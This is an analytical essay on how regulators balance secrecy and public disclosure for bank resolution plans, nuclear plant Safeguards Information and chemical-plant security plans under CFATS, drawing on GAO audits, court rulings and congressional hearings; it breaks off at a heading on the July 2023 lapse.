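Bright and colleagues thought the limited public data appeared to confirm the regulators' criticisms of the banks as a group. The data matched the criticisms of individual banks poorly. Wells Fargo's public version showed seven operational links between its important subsidiaries, against 140 at JPMorganChase, so it looked like one of the easiest to separate. Yet Wells Fargo was the only bank that failed to fix its deficiencies by the deadline, and the remaining faults were in its legal structure and shared services.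 Citigroup, with its two named supervisors, was the only bank that neither agency rejected.

This comparison is rough because the banks may have counted links differently and their plans differed. Wells Fargo planned to move its core banking business into a temporary bank set up by regulators, while six of the others planned for only the parent company to enter bankruptcy. A list of supervisors is also a poor measure of preparation. Even so, an investor with only the summaries would have had little reason to rank Wells Fargo last or Citigroup first.

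Investors do not seem to have used the summaries much. GAO read transcripts of investor conferences that five of the larger filers held between August 2014 and June 2015. The companies generally did not discuss their plans, and only three securities analysts asked about their progress. One large bank prepared for more questions from shareholders after its more detailed 2015 summary, but the extra questions did not come.

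### The secret standard

Until April 2016, the agencies did not tell the banks or the public what test they used to find a plan "not credible". GAO found that the FDIC had a written framework for the decision. FDIC staff asked whether the plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made such planning part of how it was run. The Federal Reserve used the FDIC's framework in discussions between the agencies while developing its own.

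The agencies had two main reasons. Officials said the decision required judgement, because the same fault could matter far more at one bank than at another. The FDIC also treated the framework as confidential supervisory information, the category that covers bank examination findings.

GAO answered that both agencies already published the manuals their examiners use, and that a short version of the framework would help banks find faults in their own plans. GAO also asked eight larger companies about the standard, and nearly all considered it subjective and poorly defined. One worried about spending time and money on an unclear objective.

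The agencies acted quickly on GAO's recommendations. GAO published its audit on April 12, 2016, and the next day the agencies released the assessment framework with a feedback letter for each of the eight banks. In June they published the criteria that had allowed many smaller filers to submit reduced plans, such as having less than $50 billion in US assets. GAO has since closed all of its recommendations as implemented. The speed suggests that much of this secrecy had been a habit. Officials had told GAO that disclosing the criteria for smaller firms could reveal confidential information, yet they published them within two months of the audit.

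### Why the letters told outsiders more

The regulators' published letters had several advantages over the banks' summaries. The regulators had read the protected plans and could compare all eight. They graded the plans on a small set of defined grades, so a reader could tell that State Street had done worse than Citigroup. They also named weaknesses, which the rule does not require the banks to do, and said what each bank had to fix and by when. When they reported on the October 2016 revisions, they described the steps each bank had taken and the two faults that Wells Fargo had not fixed.

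A bank has little reason to say in its public summary that it cannot be wound down safely, because the summary also goes to investors and customers.

The letters have their own weaknesses. Regulators may prefer to announce progress, since a bad verdict can also reflect badly on their supervision. A clean letter rarely shows how close a bank came to a shortcoming. Many smaller filers get a template letter instead of an individual one. The agencies have a template for foreign banks, and in 2026 they issued another for the firms in categories II and III that filed in October 2025. They also had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter in 2016 because they had mislabelled a shortcoming as a deficiency, and they later replaced Goldman Sachs's 2019 letter because of incorrect language, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agency feedback letters 2019* (2019).

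Critics also wanted better public summaries. In 2015, the Systemic Risk Council, a group of former officials and financial experts led by Sheila Bair, a former FDIC chair, praised the agencies for improving disclosure but asked for public versions that readers could compare across banks. Bright and colleagues proposed a standard data format. People GAO interviewed suggested adding a consolidated balance sheet and covering the same components at every bank.

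The risks of a run and of commercial harm justify withholding figures such as trigger levels, but they don't justify rejecting a common format, which would mostly rearrange facts that the banks already publish. Requiring every bank to count the links between its subsidiaries in the same way would also reveal little to a competitor, and would have let Bright and colleagues finish one of their tests.

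### What stress tests gave investors

Bank stress tests are a useful comparison because regulators also run them on confidential data but publish figures for each bank. In 2009, US regulators estimated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a deep recession. The regulators announced that ten of the companies together needed about $75 billion in additional capital, and gave the amount for each.

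Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, used an event study, which measures how far a share price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market's movement would explain. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps than investors had expected lost more value. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found unusually large price movements and heavier trading around many of the later stress test disclosures.

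The 2009 result suggests that investors found the size of a problem more useful than a pass or fail. Living-will letters give a grade and describe the fault, but the comparable figures, for the capital and liquidity each subsidiary would need, appear only in the protected version.

The closest equivalent for living wills is *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, in which Cetorelli and Traina (2018) compared the affected banks with a weighted group of other banks chosen to resemble them before the rule. They estimated that the rule raised the affected banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, and they interpreted the increase as a sign that investors expected less government support. Even if they are right, the paper measures the effect of the rule and not of any disclosure, so it does not show that anyone learned anything from a summary or a letter.

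An event study of the letters themselves would face practical problems. The most informative announcement came at 8 a.m. on a day in April 2016 when JPMorganChase also reported its quarterly earnings, so the two effects on its share price would be hard to separate. The agencies judged all eight banks at once, which leaves few comparable banks to measure them against. The news in most later rounds was mild.

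### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic Bank failed on May 1. Their failures did not test the plans discussed so far, because the joint rule did not cover these banks. At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, First Republic $213 billion and Signature $110 billion, all below the $250 billion threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have had to file under the original $50 billion threshold, which Congress raised in 2018. Signature and First Republic had no holding company, so a rule for holding companies would not have covered them at any size.

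Regulators had seen the danger of leaving such banks out. In 2016, Federal Reserve officials told GAO that most smaller filers posed no threat to the financial system, but that several could if they came under stress at the same time. In March 2023 the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread to other banks. Living wills are meant to make this kind of intervention unnecessary.

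The FDIC took over all three banks, so its separate rule for insured banks was the relevant one. It is unclear how far any plans filed under that rule helped FDIC staff when the banks failed. This matters for the agency's current proposal, but evidence that the plans were little use could support either stricter or lighter requirements. The FDIC tightened the rule in 2024, while Hill now prefers rapid access to operational data (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Some observers have welcomed the proposal's lighter requirements, while others remain worried (Bautzer, 2026, *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*).

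The three failures show that a published plan can help depositors only if it tells them something about a bank's weaknesses long before a run. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9 alone, and regulators closed it the next morning. The public versions of the largest banks' plans rarely gave depositors that kind of information.

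## How is nuclear security information protected, and what is published in its place?

Bank regulators publish a letter on the plan of each of the largest US banks, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes nothing comparable about a nuclear plant's defences against armed attackers. It publishes national totals once a year and, for each plant, only whether inspectors found a fault above the lowest grade.

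### What section 147 allows the NRC to keep secret

Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in June 1980. Under the section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC must prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of Safeguards Information (SGI). The information must identify the detailed measures of a particular operator or licence applicant, and the section covers three kinds:

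- how the firm protects and keeps account of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, in quantities the NRC considers significant
- how it protects other radioactive material, again in significant quantities
- how it protects the equipment vital to a plant's safety, and where that equipment is

The NRC must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly harm public safety or national security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. Even then, it may apply only "the minimum restrictions needed".

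Congress limited the NRC's power to keep information secret in two ways. The NRC cannot use the Act to stop people from disclosing the routes and quantities of shipments of nuclear waste, spent reactor fuel and some other materials. It can keep the timing secret, and its rule protects the schedules and itineraries of specific shipments until ten days after the last shipment in a series. A town can therefore learn that spent fuel passes through it, and how much, but not the dates of upcoming shipments. The section also does not let the NRC withhold anything from the authorised committees of Congress.

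The prohibition applies to everyone, including people who have never worked at a nuclear plant. A violation can bring a civil fine, and a wilful violation is a felony, according to the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). However, according to the NRC's draft guide *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2009), its staff do not normally apply the rules to information that somebody made public without knowing it was labelled as Safeguards Information.

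Section 147 also contains checks on the NRC. The NRC must report to Congress whenever it issues a new SGI rule or order, explaining what it wants to protect, why disclosure would be dangerous and why a lighter restriction would not be enough. A person who is refused a document can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the judge may read the document in private and decide independently whether the SGI label applies.

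Until May 15, 2000, the NRC had to report to Congress every quarter on how it had applied its rules and orders on Safeguards Information. Congress still receives the reasons for each new rule, but no longer gets a regular account of how officials apply it. Overuse of the secrecy label would show up in officials' daily decisions about which documents to label.

### What the label covers

The NRC implemented the statute by listing the protected information in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*. The list includes the complete security plan, the layout of alarms, patrol routes and schedules, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also includes any other analysis that reveals details of a site and meets the statute's test of harm.

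The protected information also includes the document describing the design basis threat, the NRC's term for the imagined attack that a plant must be able to defeat. The NRC's public rules describe this threat in general terms, but the attackers' detailed characteristics are protected, so the public does not know the standard that the guards must meet. This secrecy is easier to justify than that of the test for living wills, which bank regulators did not disclose until 2016, because attackers who knew exactly how strong a force a plant had prepared for could bring a stronger one.

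Under the 2009 draft guide, doubtful cases depend on how useful the information would be to somebody planning an attack. Ordinary engineering drawings that show where safety equipment sits are not SGI, and neither is the number of officers in the local police force. That number may become SGI, however, in a document that links the officers to the defence of a particular plant.

Deciding what to release from inspection reports is harder, because they matter most to the public when they contain bad news. The rule protects any passage that reveals a weakness the operator has not yet corrected. Once the operator has fixed it, the NRC may release the passage, but must first consider whether other plants have similar systems. This precaution is sensible because the weakness may still exist elsewhere, but it could keep a finding secret for years if the NRC never checks whether the other plants have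 fixed it too.

The list grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC first extended SGI through orders to individual groups of firms, and in 2008 it wrote much of this into its general rules. It added emergency planning scenarios, uncorrected weaknesses and some training material, and covered more kinds of firm. It also created a category with lighter handling rules for information whose disclosure would do less harm. The NRC said the result was the minimum it found necessary. It received only ten comment letters on the revised proposal, six from industry and one from a private individual, so outsiders did little to test that claim.

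### How a person gets access

A person who wants to read SGI has to pass through several steps.

1. Need to know. Whoever holds the document must check that the person needs it for a specific task before sharing it.

2. Criminal history. The FBI checks the person's fingerprints against its criminal records. Before 2005 the NRC could require this only of people connected with power reactors, and the Energy Policy Act of that year extended it to many other firms that the NRC regulates.

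3. Trustworthiness. The firm that grants access must judge the person trustworthy and reliable from a background check, which covers identity, employment, education, criminal history and references. The draft guide suggests looking back at least three years.

An active federal security clearance replaces the second and third steps, but it does not establish a need to know.

The NRC has no list of disqualifying offences and expects each firm to use its own judgement. The rules do not require a repeat investigation after a set number of years. SGI therefore has many more readers than a living will. They include guards, contractors and the companies that design new reactors, and the plant's operator often decides whether to trust them.

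Some officials are exempt from the fingerprinting and background checks because of their jobs. They include federal, state and local officials who plan for security incidents, members of Congress who ask for Safeguards Information (SGI) as part of their oversight work, and certain foreign representatives. In 2008 the NRC justified the exemption mainly by arguing that stopping to take fingerprints could interrupt inspections or delay a warning to the police about an imminent attack. These officials still need a reason to see the information.

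### When an opponent in a licensing case asks to see it

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone with interests that a licence may affect can ask the NRC for a hearing. The access rule has a special procedure for opponents of the licence who then want to read the security documents behind it.

The request goes first to the originator, the organisation that created the information. For a security plan, this is usually the plant's operator, which the opponent is arguing against in the case. If the NRC staff also hold the information, they decide whether the opponent has a need to know. Disputes go to the presiding officer, who runs the hearing and can overrule the originator or the staff. This matters because the staff may have taken a side too, and they often wrote the analysis that the opponent wants to attack.

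If the opponent's lawyer or expert is approved for access, the usual tool is a protective order, which lets named people use the documents in the case and forbids them to pass anything on. The parties would then argue over the documents in a closed hearing. In principle, this lets an outsider test the hidden part of a safety case without making it public.

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group that opposed spent fuel storage at California's Diablo Canyon plant, tried this route and failed. Thomas (2011) wrote the opinion in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

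The group had won an earlier ruling in 2006, when the same court held that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider a terrorist attack when it assessed the store's environmental effects. In a new assessment, the NRC staff considered several attacks they judged plausible. They concluded that the nearest resident would receive a radiation dose below 5 rem, the yearly limit for an American radiation worker, and that the store would have no significant effect on the environment. The staff did not disclose which attacks they had considered or how much radioactive material they assumed would escape.

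The group believed that the staff had left out the worst cases. It could only infer this from the published dose estimates, which looked too small to include the severe attack its own expert had in mind. It asked to see the underlying studies in a closed hearing.

The five-member Commission that heads the NRC refused, but it ordered the staff to list the documents they had relied on and identify the public-records exemption that covered each one. It also told a presiding officer to review the exemption claims. The group could use the list and the public record to dispute an exemption, but it could not read the documents. The Commission reasoned that any meaningful debate about alternative attacks would reveal classified threat assessments and security arrangements. It thought the risks of sharing this information outweighed any benefit, "even under protective order".

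The court upheld the refusal. Environmental law requires an agency to consider the effects of its decision and to inform the public, but public-records law limits what the agency must disclose. Thomas relied on a 1981 case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, in which the Supreme Court accepted that an agency might have to consider environmental effects in documents that the public could never read. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing but does not specify its form, so the NRC could decide against a closed one.

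Thomas accepted that the NRC might have procedures for closed hearings, and that the group's lawyer and expert might already hold suitable clearances. Neither point changed the result, because the NRC still had discretion over whether to let people with clearances into the argument.

The court questioned the NRC's claim that examining other attack scenarios would be impracticable, since the NRC already had ways to narrow the issues in a hearing. It also held that the NRC had to consider whatever evidence the group submitted. The court found it sufficient that the staff had told the Commission they knew about the group's scenario and that it did not change their conclusion. The Commission had also promised to act as a check on the staff's analysis.

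Someone other than its authors did read the hidden analysis, but that person was the head of the same agency. The NRC's caution is easier to defend for the classified threat assessments than for Safeguards Information, which it already lets contractors read based on an operator's judgement. A lawyer who has a federal clearance and is under a protective order does not seem to pose a greater risk than a contractor.

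The ruling is narrow because it concerned an environmental review, and the group did not dispute the NRC's exemption claims in court or accuse it of breaking its own access rule. A person who opposes a plant's security plan in a licensing case might have a stronger claim to need the plan itself. The NRC may still admit an outsider when it chooses, but the group could not obtain a right to be admitted, so a challenger cannot count on being admitted when deciding whether to bring a case.

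### The annual report

The NRC conducts a force-on-force inspection at each nuclear plant every three years. Its inspectors study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they then design attacks aimed at possible weaknesses in the defence. A mock attacking force tries to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One team of guards fights back with simulated weapons while another keeps guarding the plant.

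Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to report the results to two committees of Congress every year, "in classified form and unclassified form". The public can read the unclassified version. The latest edition, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covers 2025. The table compares it with the previous edition, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, which covers 2024. Both editions cover power plants and the two facilities that handle highly enriched uranium.

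| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 180 | 162 |
| Findings | 123 | 64 |
| Findings above the lowest grade | 2 | 2 |
| Force-on-force inspections | 19 | 18 |
| Force-on-force exercises | 38 | 33 |
| Effective defence | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| Ineffective defence | 0 | 2 |

In a marginal exercise, the guards stop the attackers from destroying a full set of vital equipment but lose part of it. An exercise is indeterminate if something unusual distorted it, such as a serious failure in how the organisers ran it. In an ineffective exercise, the operator fails to show that it can carry out its defence as planned.

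Findings fell by 48 percent in a year, while inspections fell by only 10 percent. The NRC had to pause inspections during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, but the shutdown cannot account for most of the drop in findings. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer faults in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items each procedure requires, unless an operator performed badly. A reader cannot tell from the totals whether security improved or inspectors checked less, and the banks' clean results of 2026 presented the same difficulty.

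The breakdown by subject is more informative. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects that number to fall as operators gain experience, since regular cybersecurity inspections began only in 2022. Inspectors completed 27 checks of security training and recorded no findings. Congress, researchers and the industry can use these figures to see where the fleet as a whole is weak, and the figures give an attacker very little help in choosing a plant.

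The mock attacks are harder to interpret. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, in which a plant was not defended as planned, with no more than two in any year. All eight led to findings of the lowest grade, Green, which means "very low" security significance. That is a surprisingly low grade for such a failure, though there may be a good explanation, such as mistakes that operators could correct at once. The NRC put further details of the 2025 exercises in an enclosure that the public cannot read.

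The restricted edition is marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information", a label for sensitive material that is not classified. The public edition does not link results to individual plants, so residents cannot find out whether the guards at their local plant were among those who failed. Totals hide much less for the two uranium facilities, because anyone who knows that one had no faults that year can attribute every fault to the other.

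### The signal for each plant

In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing its security findings for each plant, but it has since restored a small part of this information. The NRC normally grades a finding Green, White, Yellow or Red, in rising order of seriousness. Its website now shows whether a plant's security findings are Green or "greater than Green", but not which of the three higher colours a finding received or what was wrong.

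The NRC argues that details of a weakness could help an attacker. According to the NRC (2024), its inspectors make sure that the operator corrects each fault promptly, so the public is protected without needing to know what the fault was. A plant with a finding above Green also gets closer attention. Depending on the number and seriousness of its findings, the NRC can send extra inspectors or order the plant to shut down.

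This argument is strong for withholding a description of the fault but weaker for withholding the colour. White stands for low to moderate significance and Red for high, so a resident who sees only "greater than Green" cannot tell a minor lapse from a serious one. An attacker who reads the same website already knows which plants have the more serious findings. Still, publishing a Red finding before the operator has corrected the fault would show attackers the most promising target, which is a reason to hide the colour until then.

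After the correction, that reason is mostly gone. The fault may still exist at other plants, but the colour alone does not reveal what the fault was. Publishing the colour after a delay would let residents see whether their plant had a serious problem and how long the repair took, and judge whether the NRC had been firm with the operator. Bank regulators publish faults of this kind while the bank is still working on them, though a bank's faults do not help anybody attack it.

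### The rewriting of the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to cut unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The NRC followed with a proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), on June 26, 2026, and the public had until July 27 to comment.

The changes to SGI that the NRC explains there affect how people handle it, not who may read it or what the label covers. Currently, people may store and process SGI only on computers that nobody without authorized access to SGI can reach through a network, and the NRC must approve the devices they use to discuss it. The proposal would let them discuss SGI, without prior NRC approval, over commercial systems that meet a federal encryption standard. They could also view it from networked computers, as long as the files stayed on a protected central system. The NRC says the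 present rules are a particular burden on companies designing security into new reactors.

In 2008, the NRC described its rules for handling SGI as the minimum necessary. It now calls its current rules "very restrictive" and inconsistent with SGI's unclassified status and with a threat that comes mainly from attackers who do not work for a foreign state. Better computer security explains part of the change, as the NRC points out, but SGI was also unclassified in 2008. An agency's assurance that its rules are the minimum necessary is therefore weak evidence that they are. The quarterly reports that might have let Congress question the NRC's assurance had ended eight years before the agency gave it.

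Other parts of the proposal would affect how informative the published results are. Plants could set their own number of armed responders instead of needing at least ten. With the NRC's approval, an operator could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. Guards would take part in tactical drills twice a year instead of four times, and each would have to join a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold at least one full mock attack a year.

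The NRC (2026) presents this as a move from old, detailed instructions to performance-based standards that would let operators use better technology. It estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other subjects, would save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, sees the savings as the purpose. Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that local police have competing duties and too little training to replace dedicated guards. UCS welcomes one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection for the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactor designs need.

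Neither side can settle the argument in public, because it depends on how well guards perform against the design basis threat, and the evidence for that is in the protected version. Moving to performance standards also makes test results more important, because the public can read a rule that requires ten armed responders but not an operator's own analysis of how many it needs.

The tests are also changing, independently of the proposed rule. In 2024 the Commission decided to replace one of the two NRC-run exercises in each inspection with closer scrutiny of an exercise run by the operator. Under further changes made in 2026, the NRC will combine its 11 security inspection procedures into four, and operators will have a larger part in planning and running the mock attacks. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise run by the operator.

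The NRC wants the new exercises to help operators find their own faults, and an operator that knows its site well might find more than visiting inspectors do. But the figure of 30 effective exercises out of 33 is persuasive mainly because the NRC designed the attacks to exploit weak points. An operator that plans the attack on its own plant has a reason to make it easier. Since the scenarios are secret, the public could not tell whether a better score in 2029 came from stronger defences or easier attacks.

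The annual report should continue because the statute requires it. However, UCS says that the NRC recently eliminated the office that wrote it, the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which the NRC set up after the attacks of 2001. The office's name is on the cover of the report for 2025, and the NRC also told outsiders to contact that office for access to SGI.

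## Who could see chemical plants' security plans, and what were the neighbours told?

Unlike the rules for large banks, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required no public summary of any site's security plan. The programme's history from 2007 to 2023 therefore shows how secrecy works without a public version. Neighbours got their information from separate accident rules, mainly the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program.

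### How a plant came under the rules

Until 2006 the federal government had no authority over security at most chemical plants, as DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) explains. In October of that year Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) six months to write rules. CISA, an agency within DHS, later ran the programme. The rules, which eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* still reproduces, set out this process:

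1. A plant that held more than a set amount of any of some 300 listed chemicals filled in an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen.
2. Officials decided whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers.
3. A high-risk plant assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a site security plan, which had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, cybersecurity and background checks.
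4. Officials reviewed the plan, inspected the site and approved the plan if it was good enough. Inspectors were then supposed to return about every two years.

Officials could fine a plant up to $41,093 a day or shut it down if it disobeyed an order to fix something. In 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Congress had excluded some obvious targets, including public water systems, many of which store chlorine. It had also excluded port facilities, which have a different secrecy label. Bayer invoked that label after a fatal explosion at its West Virginia plant in 2008.

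### Nine kinds of protected record

The programme's protected category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), covers:

- a plant's assessment of its own weaknesses
- its site security plan
- documents from the official review of either one, including letters of approval
- an industry or local security scheme that officials accepted in place of a plan
- documents from inspections and audits
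- the records a plant had to keep, such as those of drills, training and security breaches
- the sensitive parts of enforcement orders and letters
- the Top-Screen and other information used to judge a plant's risk
- anything similar that the Secretary of Homeland Security chose to add

The label covered much more than the plans. A letter approving a plan was CVI even if it described no fence or camera. CISA's *Defining Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* also lists the official decision that a plant was high-risk. Residents therefore could not expect the government to tell them whether it considered a nearby plant a likely target or had approved its defences.

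Unlike the law on nuclear Safeguards Information, the CFATS rules contain no test of harm. They protect whole classes of document, whether or not a particular page would help an attacker. If a record contains both CVI and other information, officials can black out the CVI and release the rest under the Freedom of Information Act. But chemical plants, unlike banks, did not have to write their plans with a releasable part.

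### Who could read CVI

Under the rules, people had a need to know if they carried out, trained for, supervised, or gave technical or legal advice on security work that DHS had approved, funded or directed, or if they needed the information for certain legal proceedings. Federal employees and contractors qualified if their jobs required the information. DHS could give access to anyone else it chose, and could also limit who could read a particular document.

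All of these reasons concern security or its enforcement. A fire chief preparing for an ordinary leak would not clearly have qualified under any of them, and would have depended on DHS's discretion.

Readers also needed an Authorized User number. According to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024), 11,444 people applied for one in 2020, 12,931 in 2021 and 14,252 in 2022, a total of more than 38,000 applications for about 3,200 plants. Most applicants presumably worked for the plants or their contractors.

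Every page of a CVI document had to carry the category's name at the top and a warning at the bottom. Anyone who received an unmarked copy had to mark it and tell the sender. Readers had to lock documents in a safe or similar container, report leaks, and destroy their copies when they no longer needed them, although state and local governments could keep what their own laws required them to keep. Anyone who broke these rules risked a civil fine or an order to retrieve the document, and federal employees risked discipline. Unlike the nuclear law, the CFATS rules list no criminal penalty.

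CVI was also very hard to obtain in court. People who sued a plant over an explosion could not get it unless the Secretary agreed. The rules made an exception when the government took a company to court. The government could then ask to replace a protected passage with a summary, and a judge would read the original in private and allow the summary only if it gave the company enough to prepare its defence. This is a sensible way to test a summary, because someone independent compares it with the hidden text and judges whether it serves the reader's purpose. The rules offered this test only to companies accused of breaking them, not to the plants' neighbours.

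### The memo of 2011

In the summer of 2011, Rand Beers, the DHS under secretary responsible for CFATS, asked for an internal memo on the state of the programme. Penny Anderson, who had recently taken over the division that ran it, delivered the memo in November. Somebody leaked it, and Fox News published it on December 22, according to Security Magazine.

Members of Congress discussed the findings in February 2012, at a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Evaluating Internal Operation and Implementation of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2012). Representative Gene Green said that DHS had received 4,200 site security plans but had approved none of them and carried out no compliance inspections. Congress had created the programme more than five years earlier.

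A second hearing followed in March, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2013). The subcommittee's chairman, Daniel Lungren, said aloud that DHS had given final approval to none of the 4,200 plans, but in his written statement the number was fewer than 50, or less than one plan in 84. Both figures could be right if the written one included preliminary approvals. Representative Yvette Clarke said that DHS had received some $442 million for CFATS and a related programme on ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also be made into bombs. She also said that training contracts worth millions of dollars had produced no training for compliance inspectors.

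The memo blamed unqualified staff, poor training and weak management. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) found that the memo rested mainly on Anderson's observations, so some of its judgements may have been one manager's view. The count of approved plans is less open to dispute, and no member who spoke at the hearings defended it.

Congress had not known any of this. The Energy and Commerce Committee had recently voted to extend the programme for seven years, a vote that Representative Henry Waxman now called a rubber stamp. John Shimkus, who chaired its subcommittee, recalled that DHS had told members that things were going well. Lungren said that the problems had never come up in years of hearings and briefings, and that people had often cited CFATS as a model partnership between government and industry.

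Secrecy probably helped to hide the failure, though it did not cause it. Letters of approval were CVI, so reporters and researchers could not check how many DHS had issued and find that there were none. Each company knew that its own letter had not arrived, but had no easy way to learn that thousands of others were also waiting. But the CVI rules did not require DHS to keep the total from Congress or the public. Publishing the figure, none out of 4,200, would not have shown an attacker how to get into any plant. Congress would have learned of the problem without a leak if it had ordered DHS to publish that number every year, as it orders the NRC to report the results of its mock attacks.

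The leak led to changes. Lungren asked for quarterly briefings on how many plans DHS had approved. According to HSToday, GAO estimated in April 2013 that the backlog would take seven to nine years to clear, but by July 2015 it estimated that DHS could clear the 900 or so remaining plants in nine to 12 months, and DHS later cleared them all. DHS, and later CISA, also began publishing monthly totals of inspections and approvals. In December 2014 Congress renewed the programme for four years, with faster approval for lower-risk plants and protection for employees who reported problems, according to C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities*.

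### Did the hidden plans make plants safer?

The best evidence that CFATS reduced danger is that plants cut or changed their stocks of dangerous chemicals. More than 2,700 had done so and left the high-risk list by September 2012, according to DHS (2012). This had little to do with the security plans, since a plant could escape the rules by holding less, and many did so before DHS had approved any plans. Some of these plants might have reduced their stocks anyway, and some of the chemicals may have moved to other sites.

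The evidence that the plans themselves improved security is weaker. In 2014 Republican staff on the Senate homeland security committee reported that DHS had spent $595 million but inspected almost none of the plants it considered high-risk, according to an Associated Press story in Insurance Journal (2014). The staff saw little evidence that the money had reduced the risk of an attack, The Washington Times (2014) reports. DHS carried out many more inspections after that. An HSToday article written after the programme ended credits CFATS with improving security at high-risk plants by an average of nearly 60 percent.

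Nobody outside the government could check such a figure while the programme ran, because the plans and inspection records behind it were CVI. Even the government would now find it hard to check. GAO requested the CFATS inspection and enforcement data for its September 2026 report, *Chemical Security*, but judged them too unreliable to use because CISA no longer maintained them in a way that ensured their quality.

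### What local emergency planners could see

Firefighters have a better claim than most outsiders to know what is inside a chemical plant, because they may have to go in. Under the CFATS rules, DHS was to share CVI with state and local officials as appropriate. But under CISA's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, those officials qualify for access for the same security-related reasons as everyone else.

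In August 2018 GAO reviewed how well the sharing worked. DHS offered officials some CFATS data through an online system called the IP Gateway. GAO contacted 15 local emergency planning committees, which bring together firefighters, police, health officials and companies to prepare for chemical accidents. The committees covered 373 high-risk plants. Officials from 13 of the 15 told GAO they could not access the CFATS data in the system.

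These committees also get information under a 1986 law, which requires many plants to send them and the local fire department a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals. GAO found that more than 200 of the chemicals on the CFATS list might fall outside this law, so for some substances the protected data could have been the only record.

Secrecy did contribute here, though more because access took effort than because it was banned. DHS had the power to give these officials access, and it agreed when GAO recommended that it promote wider use of the system. Fifteen committees are too few to show how common the problem was nationally. But firefighters mostly need to know which chemicals a plant holds, how much, and in which building, and they have no use for the positions of its cameras. Because one label covered both, they had to meet the standard for the more dangerous information, the camera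 positions, to learn about the chemicals.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the threshold for filing a Top-Screen, but its owner had never filed one, so DHS had never judged the site's risk. The company had, however, reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the state of Texas under the inventory law. It had also filed an accident-prevention plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but the plan covered its ammonia tanks, because ammonium nitrate is not on that programme's list.

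Secrecy did not cause this disaster. The depot had no CFATS plan, so there was no protected document that could have warned anyone. Even a plan might not have prevented the fire, because CFATS treated this kind of fertilizer mainly as something a bomb-maker might steal, and the plan would have been largely about locks and fences. Federal accident investigators concentrated on other failures, including how poorly prepared the firefighters were for a fertilizer explosion.

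Secrecy may have made it slightly harder to notice that the depot was missing from the programme. Top-Screen filings were CVI, so Texas officials had no public list of reporting sites to check. DHS could still have found the depot by privately comparing its own filings with the state's inventories. Later in 2013 President Obama ordered DHS, the EPA and other agencies to improve how they dealt with chemical risks.

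### The lapse of July 2023

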